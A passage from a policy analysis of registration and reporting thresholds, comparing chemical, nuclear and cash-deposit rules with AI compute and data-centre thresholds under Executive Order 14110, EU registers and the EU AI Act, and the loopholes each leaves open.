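Aggregation rules only help with chemicals that the regulator has chosen to count. In 2002 the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal body that investigates industrial accidents, published *Improving Reactive Hazard Management*, a study of accidents caused by uncontrolled chemical reactions. The study identified 167 serious incidents between January 1980 and June 2001, 48 of which killed a total of 108 people. More than half of the 167 involved chemicals that neither the OSHA nor the EPA process safety rules covered.

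OSHA had listed 137 highly hazardous chemicals, 38 of them for their reactivity. It took those 38 from the substances rated 3 or 4 in a fire-safety handbook, which rated the instability of 325 substances from 0 to 4 to help emergency crews. Only 10% of the incidents involved a chemical with a published rating of 3 or 4. About 60% involved chemicals that were rated 0 (no special hazard) or had no rating. The EPA had not selected any chemicals for reactivity.

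A longer list would have helped only partly, because a substance's reactivity depends on temperature, pressure, impurities and what else is in the tank. In 36% of the incidents, incompatible chemicals came into contact, and two chemicals that are fairly safe alone can be dangerous together. The CSB concluded that lists were an inadequate way to regulate reactive hazards and regulators had to consider combinations of chemicals and the conditions of each process.

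The fact that more than half of the accidents involved unlisted chemicals does not by itself prove that the lists were badly chosen. Unlisted chemicals vastly outnumber listed ones, so they would account for many accidents even if each were much safer. The rules may also have prevented some accidents with listed chemicals. The CSB acknowledged that its data were limited and could not establish how often reactive accidents occurred. The better evidence against the lists is that over 90% of the incidents involved hazards already described in public literature. Companies could have looked these hazards up, but the lists did not require companies to manage most of them.

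One of the incidents was a 1999 explosion at Concept Sciences in Pennsylvania that killed five people. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's (CSB) *Incident Data* (2003) notes that one of the dead was a member of the public and that the EPA's rule did not cover the chemical, hydroxylamine. The CSB asked OSHA and the EPA to extend their rules to reactive hazards, using objective criteria such as the heat a reaction releases or a process's accident history. A year later, neither agency had decided whether to do so, according to EHS Today's *Reactive Hazards* (2003).

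### Declaration quantities in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons and makes its member states declare industrial activity that could contribute to them. Three lists, called schedules, rank chemicals by how close they are to being weapons and how much legitimate industry uses them. The treaty's Verification Annex sets these annual quantities:

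| Chemicals | Example | Declare above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, made for research or medicine | Sarin | 100 g | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2, one incapacitating agent | BZ | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | Amiton | 100 kg | 1 t |
| Schedule 2, ingredients for weapons | Thiodiglycol | 1 t | 10 t |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 t | 200 t |
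| Most other organic chemicals | – | 200 t | 200 t |

The threshold for phosgene is 300,000 times the threshold for sarin, and the difference in toxicity explains only part of that gap. Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, and 30 tonnes could kill a great many people. But plastics manufacturers also use it in enormous quantities, so a threshold of a few kilograms would overwhelm inspectors with declarations from ordinary factories. The thresholds are a compromise between limiting the danger and limiting the burden on industry.

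The treaty partly protects against splitting. For Schedule 2 chemicals, a state must declare a plant that exceeded the threshold quantity in any of the previous three years or expects to exceed it in the next, so one year below the threshold does not take a plant off the list. But the threshold applies to each plant within a site. A state need not declare two plants at one site that each make 25 tonnes of phosgene, but it must declare a single plant that makes 35 tonnes.

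Under the treaty, a toxic chemical intended for a banned use is a chemical weapon in any quantity, whether or not it is on a schedule. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that were not then on the schedules. The attack was still illegal, but the declaration rules for Schedule 1 did not apply to Novichoks until member states added them, which they agreed to do in 2019. A ban based on purpose can therefore cover new chemicals, but inspectors still need a list to know which sites to visit.

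### How much nuclear material matters

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programmes to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. It plans inspections around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material with which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains the chain reaction) in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which would need more processing first.

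This is a goal for detection rather than an exemption, since states with normal safeguards must also account for smaller amounts. The IAEA plans for a state that removes a significant quantity either all at once or a little at a time over a year.

Critics have long argued that the figures are too high. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, which is less than a significant quantity, and weapon designs have improved since 1945. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed in 1995 that the IAEA reduce the figures roughly eightfold. The agency's figures are higher partly because they allow for material lost in making a weapon, but a state with a skilled weapons programme might lose very little.

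Inspectors would also find a lower figure harder to meet, and at large plants they already struggle to meet the existing one by measurement alone. If a plant extracts 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year from used reactor fuel, and its accounts have a standard error of 1% of that total, the error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors could detect a loss with 95% probability and only a 5% chance of a false alarm if it were at least about 3.3 times the standard error, or 264 kilograms. Cameras, seals and more frequent accounting help to close this gap, but lowering the official figure from 8 kilograms to 1 would not improve the measurements.

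States with very little nuclear material can get lighter treatment under an agreement called a small quantities protocol, which about a hundred states have had. The limits apply to the country as a whole, so spreading material among several sites does not help. They include 10 tonnes of natural uranium, and 1 kilogram in total of plutonium and enriched uranium, with the uranium weighted by enrichment:

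- Plutonium counts at its full weight.
- Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts as its weight × enrichment.
- Uranium enriched to less than 20% counts as its weight × 5 × enrichment².

Ten kilograms of uranium enriched to 20% therefore count as 2 kilograms, which is over the limit, while the same weight enriched to 5% counts as only 0.125 kilograms. Like the Seveso sum, this weighting measures different materials on one scale.

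Under the original protocol, the IAEA largely had to trust a state's claim that it was below the limits. A state that met them, and had no nuclear material in a facility such as a reactor, did not have to submit an initial inventory, and the IAEA gave up most of its rights to inspect. In 2005 the agency's board changed the standard text to require an inventory, restore inspection rights and exclude any state that had a nuclear facility or had decided to build one. Existing protocols changed only if each state agreed. Saudi Arabia, which obtained the old version in 2005 and later began building a research reactor, did not ask to end its protocol until 2024.

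### Cash deposits and intent

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government. A customer could try to avoid the report by depositing the money in smaller amounts. *31 U.S. Code § 5324*, a guide by the law firm Federal Criminal Defense Advocates, describes this as structuring. Under an aggregation rule, a bank must add together several cash deposits made in one day if it knows they are by or for the same person.

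That rule does not cover someone who spreads deposits over several days, or across banks that do not see each other's records. A longer period would catch more of these people, but it would also produce reports on many ordinary shops, and patient customers could still spread their deposits over an even longer time. Congress therefore made it a crime to act, in the words of the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, "for the purpose of evading" the report. The law took effect in January 1987. FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* gives the maximum prison sentence as five years, or ten if the person was also breaking another US law or took part in a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

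Below $10,000, the legality of a deposit thus depends on why someone chose the amount. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,500 because the shop took that much over the weekend has done nothing wrong. Someone with $19,000 who makes two deposits of $9,500 to avoid the report has committed a crime, and Combs (2026), in *§ 5324*, notes that this holds even if the money came from a lawful source.

The courts then had to decide what a person must have known to be guilty of structuring. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino $160,000 and went from bank to bank buying cheques for just under $10,000 each. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not shown that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress changed the law within months. According to the Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033 Structuring*, prosecutors since September 1994 have had to prove only that the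 person meant to evade the report.

This approach requires named customers and institutions that keep records. If people could deposit cash anonymously, four deposits of $9,000 by one person would look like deposits by four people. Banks also have to keep records of deposits below the threshold, because investigators may notice the pattern only months later and have to collect evidence from several banks. Banks must report suspicious transactions at a lower threshold, generally $5,000, so splitting a deposit to avoid one report can trigger another. When a chemical company stores its own stock, no outside party records every transaction the way a bank does for its customers. Cloud companies are closer to banks, and a proposal to register clusters of AI chips applies the same idea to them.

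Judging intent from a pattern of payments can also hurt innocent people. Some small businesses deposit just under $10,000 because their insurance covers only that much cash on the premises, or because a bank clerk told them it saves paperwork. The tax authorities could seize an account on suspicion of structuring without charging anyone with a crime. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of these cases and found that the money was lawful in about nine out of ten. In 2019 Congress restricted such seizures to cases where the money came from an illegal source or the structuring was meant to conceal another crime.

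## The 2023 US reporting order and lists of data centres by power

Executive Order 14110 was the first law to contain a working compute threshold, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that trained very large models and from anyone who held a very large computing cluster. The cluster reports would have amounted to a register of possible AI training sites.

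The threshold for models was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies developing such a model, or showing an intent to, had to tell the government about:

- their training plans, and how they protected the training process from interference
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how they guarded them
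- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour, such as help with making biological weapons or an ability to copy itself

Companies and individuals that held a large cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power, whether or not they trained anything. A cluster counted as large if its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter", were connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), and could in theory perform 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

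The order did not require anyone to get permission to train a model or build a cluster. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industries that matter to national defence. The thresholds were provisional, since the order required the Commerce Department to set its own and keep them up to date.

### How many chips make 10^20

The order did not specify how to measure a chip's speed. Chips run faster, but less precisely, when they store each number in fewer bits. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training when the order came out, and at twice that with 8-bit numbers. Chipmakers often advertise speeds twice as high again by assuming sparsity, a feature that skips half the multiplications when enough of the numbers are zero. Developers rarely use sparsity in training,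 but the order referred to a "theoretical maximum", which could include it.

| Format | H100s needed for 10^20 per second | H100s needed if sparsity counts |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | about 101,000 | about 50,500 |
| 8-bit | about 50,500 | about 25,300 |

The same threshold could therefore mean 25,000 chips or 101,000. In September 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI announced a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis. Without sparsity, a cluster of exactly that size falls about 1% short of the threshold if counted at 16 bits, but reaches nearly double the threshold at 8 bits.

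Newer chips widen the range. Nvidia's B200 performs about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits and 9 × 10^15 at 4 bits, a format engineers have since begun to use for training. About 44,000 B200s would reach the threshold at 16 bits, and about 11,000 at 4 bits. A regulator can avoid this problem by naming the format or by giving more weight to operations on longer numbers.

### The Commerce Department's proposal

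Commerce did not wait for a permanent rule. On 26 January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning large models. In September it proposed a regular reporting system in the Federal Register (2024), which also changed the definition of a cluster:

- The machines no longer had to be in a single data centre.
- The minimum network speed rose from 100 to 300 Gbit/s.
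- Sparsity did not count.
- A multiplication followed by an addition counted as two operations, as is usual in the industry.

This settled whether sparsity counted but didn't specify a number format, so the threshold could still be either 50,500 or 101,000 H100s. Commerce left biological models to a separate survey.

Anyone covered would have had to email the Commerce Department every quarter, listing any large training run or new cluster planned for the next six months. A company planning to start a run in September, for example, would have had to report it by 15 April. The department would then have sent detailed questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. If the answers were incomplete, the company would have had 14 days to correct them.

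A company that fell below the thresholds would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting. The Chemical Weapons Convention's three-year look-back is similar, and both rules make it less useful to drop below a threshold briefly.

The proposal also defined training broadly enough to include fine-tuning, a point the order had left unclear. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) later warned in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that under the order a developer could train a model to just below the threshold and then improve it by fine-tuning. Commerce's definition only partly solved this problem, because the proposed threshold applied to "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations. If a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations in a first run and 2 × 10^25 in a later one, the model would have taken 1.1 × 10^26 in total, but neither run would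 be above the threshold. A rule for adding together runs on the same model would have made it clear that the total counted.

### When two sites are one cluster

The location and network conditions determine whether a cluster still counts after its owner divides it. The table applies both definitions to some invented sites, using each H100's computing speed at 16-bit precision without sparsity. At that rate, 60,000 chips are below the threshold and 120,000 are above it.

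| Chips | 2023 order | 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 120,000 in one building, with 400 Gbit/s links | One cluster, must report | One cluster, must report |
| 60,000 in each of two neighbouring buildings, with 400 Gbit/s links | Unclear | One cluster, must report |
| 60,000 in each of two states, with 400 Gbit/s links | Two clusters, no report | Probably one cluster, must report |
| 120,000 in one building, with 200 Gbit/s links | One cluster, must report | No report, if the speed applies to each link |

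The order did not define "datacenter", so it is unclear whether chips in neighbouring buildings count together. If the word means a building, a company could split its chips evenly between two neighbouring buildings and report neither half. If it means a campus, the company would have to report them. Sites in different states are clearly separate data centres. If 8-bit operations are counted, however, each site's 60,000 chips exceed the threshold, and the company would have to report each site anyway.

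Dropping the location condition closed most of this gap but created a different problem. Both versions covered machines that were "transitively connected", so if A is linked to B and B to C, A and C belong to the same cluster. Taken literally, this means a single 400 Gbit/s cable between two states would join all the machines at both ends into one cluster. If 60,000 chips shared that cable, each would get less than 7 megabits per second, which is slower than many home internet connections and far too slow for ordinary training. A large cloud company already has faster links between its regions, so its entire network might count as one cluster. The text of the proposed rule refers to "data center networking", which might exclude long-distance cables, but the department's explanation of the rule uses only the word "networking".

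A better test would probably measure how much data can pass between the two groups of chips, relative to the number of chips in each. It would be harder to apply than a fixed speed threshold, and new training methods that need less communication would weaken it.

Companies also have ordinary reasons to divide their clusters. The Hyperdimensional newsletter essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* notes that it may be easier to find two gigawatts of electricity in each of five places than ten gigawatts in one. It argues that distributed training would let a developer stay below any single-facility threshold, and treats this as a smaller risk from the leading AI companies than from others who might want to hide. It also acknowledges that nobody then knew how many sites a run could use, how far apart they could be, or whether the method would work across data centres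 with different owners.

Under the order, a company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations had to report it wherever the chips were, so splitting a cluster did not by itself hide a large model. The exception was a clause telling Commerce to propose rules that would require US cloud companies to report certain training runs by foreign customers. Until Commerce set its own criteria, this clause covered only runs that both used more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster in a single data centre capable of 10^20 operations per second. Requiring both conditions spared cloud companies some paperwork, but it let a foreign developer avoid the report by splitting a run between two data centres.

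### A register that never opened

In September 2024 Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. The range is wide given that Commerce had surveyed the industry eight months earlier, though it may have been kept vague to protect confidential answers. Commerce expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or at least 333 hours per company. The companies were all large and could presumably spare the staff time.

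The order's threshold for models, 10^26 operations, was higher than the compute used to train nearly every model that existed. Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model that had passed it by the end of 2024. A list of finished models would have been empty or nearly empty, but the order could still produce information because companies had to report what they were planning.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Commerce had not finalised its proposal, which the AI policy database AGORA still classed as a draft in November 2024 (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). The regular quarterly reports never began, although several state laws later kept the 10^26 figure. The survey answers remain secret because the Defense Production Act forbids publishing them unless the president decides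 that secrecy would harm national defence. This makes it hard to judge how honestly companies reported, or whether anyone changed a cluster to avoid reporting.

### The EU's 500-kilowatt register

Registers based on electrical power have lasted longer, partly because governments created them for other reasons. The EU's register covers data centres whose computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts (kW). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out what operators must report and is still in force. According to CMS's *Specification of the European publication obligations for data centres*, operators must give each site's name, location, owner and type, and details of its operation. The European Commission wants the data so it can track energy and water use.

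Many sites did not report at first. European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), a study by outside consultants, counted reports from 770 data centres in the first round, out of an estimated 2,199. That is 35%, but the rate varied enormously between countries:

| Country | Estimated data centres | Reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
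| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |

Six countries had no usable reports. One of them, Estonia, had sent ranges rather than exact figures for three data centres, and the consultants left these out.

The 35% is not really a compliance rate, because the estimate of 2,199 includes data centres of every size, some of which had no duty to report, and relies partly on a directory that operators join voluntarily. The reports also include smaller sites, some in Germany, where the threshold is 300 kW. Only 608 of the 770 were known to be above 500 kW, and those 608 make up 28% of the estimated total. The true rate is higher than 28% if many of the sites that did not report were small, and lower if the directory missed many large ones. Nobody could calculate the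 true rate, because no member state could give the consultants a full count of its own data centres. The US chemical programme had the same difficulty, because its officials did not know everyone who should have declared.

Some operators may not have had all the information. More than half the reporting sites were colocation centres, where a landlord provides space, power and cooling for customers' servers. The landlord can read the electricity meter but may know little about the servers. National authorities caused other gaps. Germany and the Netherlands submitted their data late, and Ireland struggled to set up a system for collecting it.

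Reports could also be incomplete. The Uptime Institute (2025), which studies and certifies data centres, found that 27% of reporting facilities in the Netherlands had left out their energy use, the main figure the register was meant to collect. These facilities were larger on average than the others, making up 48% of the floor space in the register.

The Commission must keep individual reports confidential and can publish only national and EU totals, so outsiders cannot easily fill these gaps, according to Inside Energy & Environment's *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU* (2024). But the Netherlands published all its 2024 forms under its own law, according to the Uptime Institute, and operators fear that other countries will do the same.

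The EU now plans to publish more. In autumn 2026 the Commission adopted a rating scheme for sites of 500 kW and above, subject to two months of scrutiny by the European Parliament and the Council. Mondaq's *Data Centres* (2026) reports that the database would produce a public label for each site by 15 August 2027 and every year after. The labels' topics include energy efficiency, water and renewable power. They would make a missing site easier to notice, but would not identify a site's chips or what they are used for.

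### Megawatt thresholds in Britain

Under the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, power determines which data centres count as important enough to need protection from attacks and failures. As introduced, the bill would cover data centres of 1 megawatt (MW) or more if they serve outside customers, and of 10 MW or more if they serve only their owner. Their operators would have to manage security risks and report serious incidents.

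The higher threshold makes sense for cyber-security, since the failure of a company's private data centre mostly harms that company. It would make less sense for AI, because a developer training models on its own equipment could presumably build ten times as much capacity before the law applied.

Power can be converted into a rough maximum number of chips. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so 500 kW could run at most about 710 of them. The next table assumes that all the power goes to H100s running at 40% utilisation. Real sites would have fewer chips, because the rest of each server needs electricity too.

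| Power threshold | Most H100s | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 500 kW (EU) | about 710 | about 405 days |
| 1 MW (UK, outside customers) | about 1,430 | about 203 days |
| 10 MW (UK, owner only) | about 14,300 | about 20 days |
| 100 MW (US permits) | about 143,000 | about 2 days |

The 100 MW figure comes from a July 2025 White House order to speed up permits for large AI data centres. Reaching it brings a site benefits rather than duties. The figure applies to the combined new electrical load for training, inference, simulation and synthetic data generation.

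The European threshold is low enough to cover practically any site that could train a leading model, but it also covers many sites that are too small to do so. The median reporting data centre had about 1.3 MW of computing equipment, and only 55 reported more than 10 MW. A regulator looking for training sites could start with those 55, if the largest sites had all reported.

Newer chips would shorten all the times in the table. The B200, rated at 1,000 watts, performs about 1.6 times as many 16-bit operations per watt as the H100.

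### Malaysia's plan to compare chips with electricity

Malaysia wants to use power figures to find missing chips. Some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported AI chips legally and then shipped them abroad, in breach of US export controls. On 12 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced a law requiring data centres to disclose how many AI chips they import and how much electricity they use. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that the government also wants to know each site's location, its operator and the major cloud companies behind it. Malaysia had approved 117 data-centre projects, 55 of which were operating.

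The law does not exist yet, so there is no compliance rate to report. The government expects to put a bill to Parliament in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Johari has since limited the chip disclosure to chips under US export controls. On 1 December he told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that he had asked Washington for a list of the buyers.

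Comparing a site's declared chips with its electricity use could reveal that many are idle or missing, but it couldn't confirm that they are there. Suppose a company declares 10,000 H100s, which need 7 MW at their rated power, but its data centre never draws more than 2 MW. Most of the chips must be switched off, barely working, not installed or somewhere else, and an inspector would have good reason to visit. If the site draws 12 MW, the chips may be there, or other machines may be using the power.

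Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* makes a similar objection. Chips do not always draw their rated power, and the power used by cooling and other equipment varies from site to site. Companies may also install chips long after importing them. The article concludes that a reliable count would need physical audits or a way of tracking individual chips. Johari had not said whether operators would have to give serial numbers or admit inspectors.

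The power a site reserves is an even poorer guide. In June 2025 Malaysian data centres were using 603 MW, or 47% of the 1,276 MW they had declared as their maximum demand, according to w.media's *Data centers in Malaysia consume 50% of declared demand; risks stranded assets* (2025). The country's Energy Commission suspected that some applications were speculative. Malaysia now plans to charge operators for capacity they reserve but do not use, which should bring declared demand closer to actual use.

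None of these registers shows whether a site trains models or only runs them for customers. Both can use the same amount of electricity, and a cluster can switch between them without new construction. A regulator can use a register of power to find sites to visit, but it would need records from the operator or the customers renting the chips to learn what the chips are doing.

### Counting cooling units from orbit

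Very large data centres are also hard to hide. Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes a database of them that does not depend on declarations. Its researchers find sites through news reports, company statements and permits, then buy satellite images to follow construction. Almost all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so they count the cooling units outside and estimate the site's power from how much heat these can remove. They check this estimate against permits for generators and electrical connections, then estimate the number of chips from what is publicly known about the type installed.

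Errors add up when a site's power is estimated from its cooling equipment, because cooling units of similar size can have different capacities, owners usually install spares, and a finished building may not yet be full of chips. An independent estimate would still be a useful check on a declaration. A company that reported a 20 MW site could not easily explain cooling equipment for 200 MW.

The database's greater weakness is its coverage. When Epoch launched it in November 2025, it included 13 large American sites, which Epoch estimated held about 15% of the world's AI computing power. It has focused on campuses that use or will use about 100 MW or more. The cluster reports in the 2023 order would have covered sites of about the same size, since 101,000 H100s need about 70 MW for the chips alone and perhaps twice that with servers and cooling.

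Below that size, images are much less informative. A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs roughly 14 MW on the same assumptions and can fit into part of an ordinary data centre, where it shares cooling with machines doing unrelated work. Nothing on the roof would distinguish it from the other machines, yet it could train a model using more than 10^25 FLOP in about a month.

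## The EU and US state laws that list developers by training compute

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, counts the operations used to train a model, wherever the chips were, so it covers even models trained at sites too small to spot from orbit. It applies to any company that offers the model on the EU market, even one based elsewhere, so a developer can't avoid it by moving a training run abroad. Laws in California, New York and Illinois (SB 315) also use training compute, and the California and New York laws add a test of the developer's revenue.

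### The presumption at 10^25

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These models can do many tasks, and their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Their developers must test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

Capabilities are hard to compare, so the Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the presumption works. They do not bind companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

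A developer must estimate the model's total training compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining the method. If it is lower, the developer must keep tracking the total, because later training could push the model over the threshold. A notification this early has limited value for judging risk. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, therefore recommends further reports when training ends and when the model is final.

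When a developer notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. It must support this with evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores, and the extra duties apply until the Commission decides. The developer cannot rely on safeguards, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage the risk, not a reason to take the model off the list. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

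This right becomes more important over time because the threshold is fixed while the most advanced models keep improving. A model just above 10^25 is therefore less and less likely to be one of the most advanced. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above the threshold at the end of 2024. Erben and colleagues think the law should concentrate on the top 10 to 20 models, and recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year.

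There is also a case for lowering the threshold, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. The choice depends on whether the regulator wants to cover the most advanced models or all models above a fixed level of ability. The Act defines its category by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold. The Commission can do so through a delegated act, without amending the whole law.

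The Commission can also designate a model whose total is below 10^25, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria in an annex to the Act include the model's size, its training data, its test results and how many people and businesses use it. A developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. This power makes it less useful to stop just short of the threshold, but doing so still shifts the burden of making the case from the developer to the Commission, which first has to notice the model.

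### What counts toward the total

The Commission's general rule is to count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. Its guidelines give examples of what to include and what to leave out:

| Computation | Counted? |
|---|---|
| The main training run, fine-tuning and any other training that changes the model's weights | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including data the developer throws away | Yes |
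| Training other models whose weights become part of this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a larger model that teaches this one | No |
| Training a separate model that scores this one's answers | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Failed experiments from which only the staff learned something | No |

Synthetic data is text or other material that an AI model generates for use in training. Developers often generate far more than they need and keep the best of it.

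For most large language models, training takes about 6 operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a fragment of text). Generating a token takes about 2. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters, using some text from a different model with 200 billion:

| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run on 14 trillion tokens | 6 × 100 billion × 14 trillion | 8.4 × 10^24 |
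| Generating 3 trillion tokens of synthetic data | 2 × 200 billion × 3 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Later training on 2 trillion tokens | 6 × 100 billion × 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| **Total** | | **1.08 × 10^25** |

The developer must notify the Commission even though the main run used only 84% of the threshold amount, because the compute used to generate discarded data also counts. If the developer kept a tenth of the synthetic text and had to count only the compute for that part, the total would be 9.72 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

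Erben and colleagues would leave out synthetic data that could be reused to train other models, which would bring the total down to 9.6 × 10^24. They argue that auditors cannot easily tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text or which model wrote it, but acknowledge that the Act's explanatory text lists synthetic data generation as something to count. The Commission makes an exception only for publicly accessible data. This exception is practical because such data looks like any other text on the internet, but it means that two identical models can have different totals depending on whether someone published the data.

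The Commission counts every operation equally toward the EU total, whether the chip works with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. This avoids a problem with the cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110, which could mean very different numbers of chips depending on the number format. Erben and colleagues note that ignoring the format loses little accuracy, because models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well at 16 and 32 bits.

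The factor of 6 may not hold for more radical designs such as BitNet, an experimental type of model that replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations. Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor might fall to 0.16 for such models. But they derive this from energy savings, and a chip that uses 38 times less energy has not necessarily performed 38 times fewer operations.

The Commission also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 could have a true total of 1.17 × 10^25 and still be within the margin. The figure has to be the developer's best judgement, so developers may not deliberately subtract 30%, but it would be hard to prove that a company had chosen the low end on purpose.

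### When another firm modifies the model

Many firms further train a model that someone else developed. If they do this on the original developer's behalf, their work counts as the developer's own. Otherwise, the Commission considers a firm responsible for the modified model only if the change is significant, and its guideline threshold is more than a third of the computation used to train the original. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes this threshold as a presumption within a case-by-case assessment.

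| Original model | Other firm's training | Share of original | Combined total | Is the other firm responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^24 | 20% | 3.6 × 10^25 | Probably not |
| 3 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 40% | 4.2 × 10^25 | Yes, including systemic-risk duties |
| 9 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 30% | 1.17 × 10^25 | Probably not |
| 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 40% | 1.26 × 10^25 | Yes, including systemic-risk duties |

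In the third row, the combined training compute is above 10^25, but the original developer stopped below that threshold and the other firm used too little compute to become responsible for the model. It seems that nobody has to notify the Commission, though the Commission could still designate the model. The same could happen if several firms each made a modest change to the same model in turn.

The Commission chose a relative figure because a given change takes more computation on a larger model. But for the largest models, a third of the original compute is more than it takes to put a new model on the list. A firm could use 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the listing threshold, to modify a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train, and still not reach the guideline figure. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have used a fixed amount. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, fine-tuning a covered model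 with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have created a new covered model.

If a firm cannot estimate how much computation went into the original model, it should use a threshold of a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach these levels and says it may change its approach.

### Four gaps in the count

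Before the guidelines came out, Pistillo and Villalobos identified four ways a model can be more capable than its training compute suggests. All four are normal engineering methods, and most developers who use them do so to save money or improve a product.

Fine-tuning is the simplest way to evade a compute threshold, as the example of two training runs under the US order showed. The EU prevents this within a single company by counting the compute from all its later work on a model toward the same total. Other firms can still use this method if their changes take less than a third of the original model's training compute.

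Pistillo and Villalobos would start counting fine-tuning at 15% of the original computation. They take this from Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind study of how a model's prediction errors, or loss, fall as training compute grows. Loss varied by about 1% by chance, so they look for an improvement of 2%. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, the necessary increase is:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

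That is 14.4% more computation, which Pistillo and Villalobos round up. The calculation gives the smallest improvement researchers could reliably detect, which may have little to do with danger. They themselves cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original computation.

The Commission's threshold of one third may nevertheless be too high. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of the computation for its R1 model on later training that improved its reasoning, which equals a quarter of the computation used in the earlier stage. If another firm had done this later training on DeepSeek's model, it would have stayed below the threshold.

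The next gap comes from reusing models. In distillation, a smaller student model learns from the output of a larger teacher model. Two related methods, kickstarting and reincarnation, use trained AI agents to speed up the training of new ones. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can cut the computation needed by up to a factor of ten. The usual reduction may be smaller. In one set of experiments they cite, the best distilled models matched the others with 60% less computation, a factor of 2.5.

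The EU guidelines leave most of this gap open. They count the compute used to train the student and the compute the teacher uses to generate private data, but not the compute used to train the teacher. If training the teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, generating the data took 10^24 and training the student took 4 × 10^24, the student's total is only 5 × 10^24, half the threshold.

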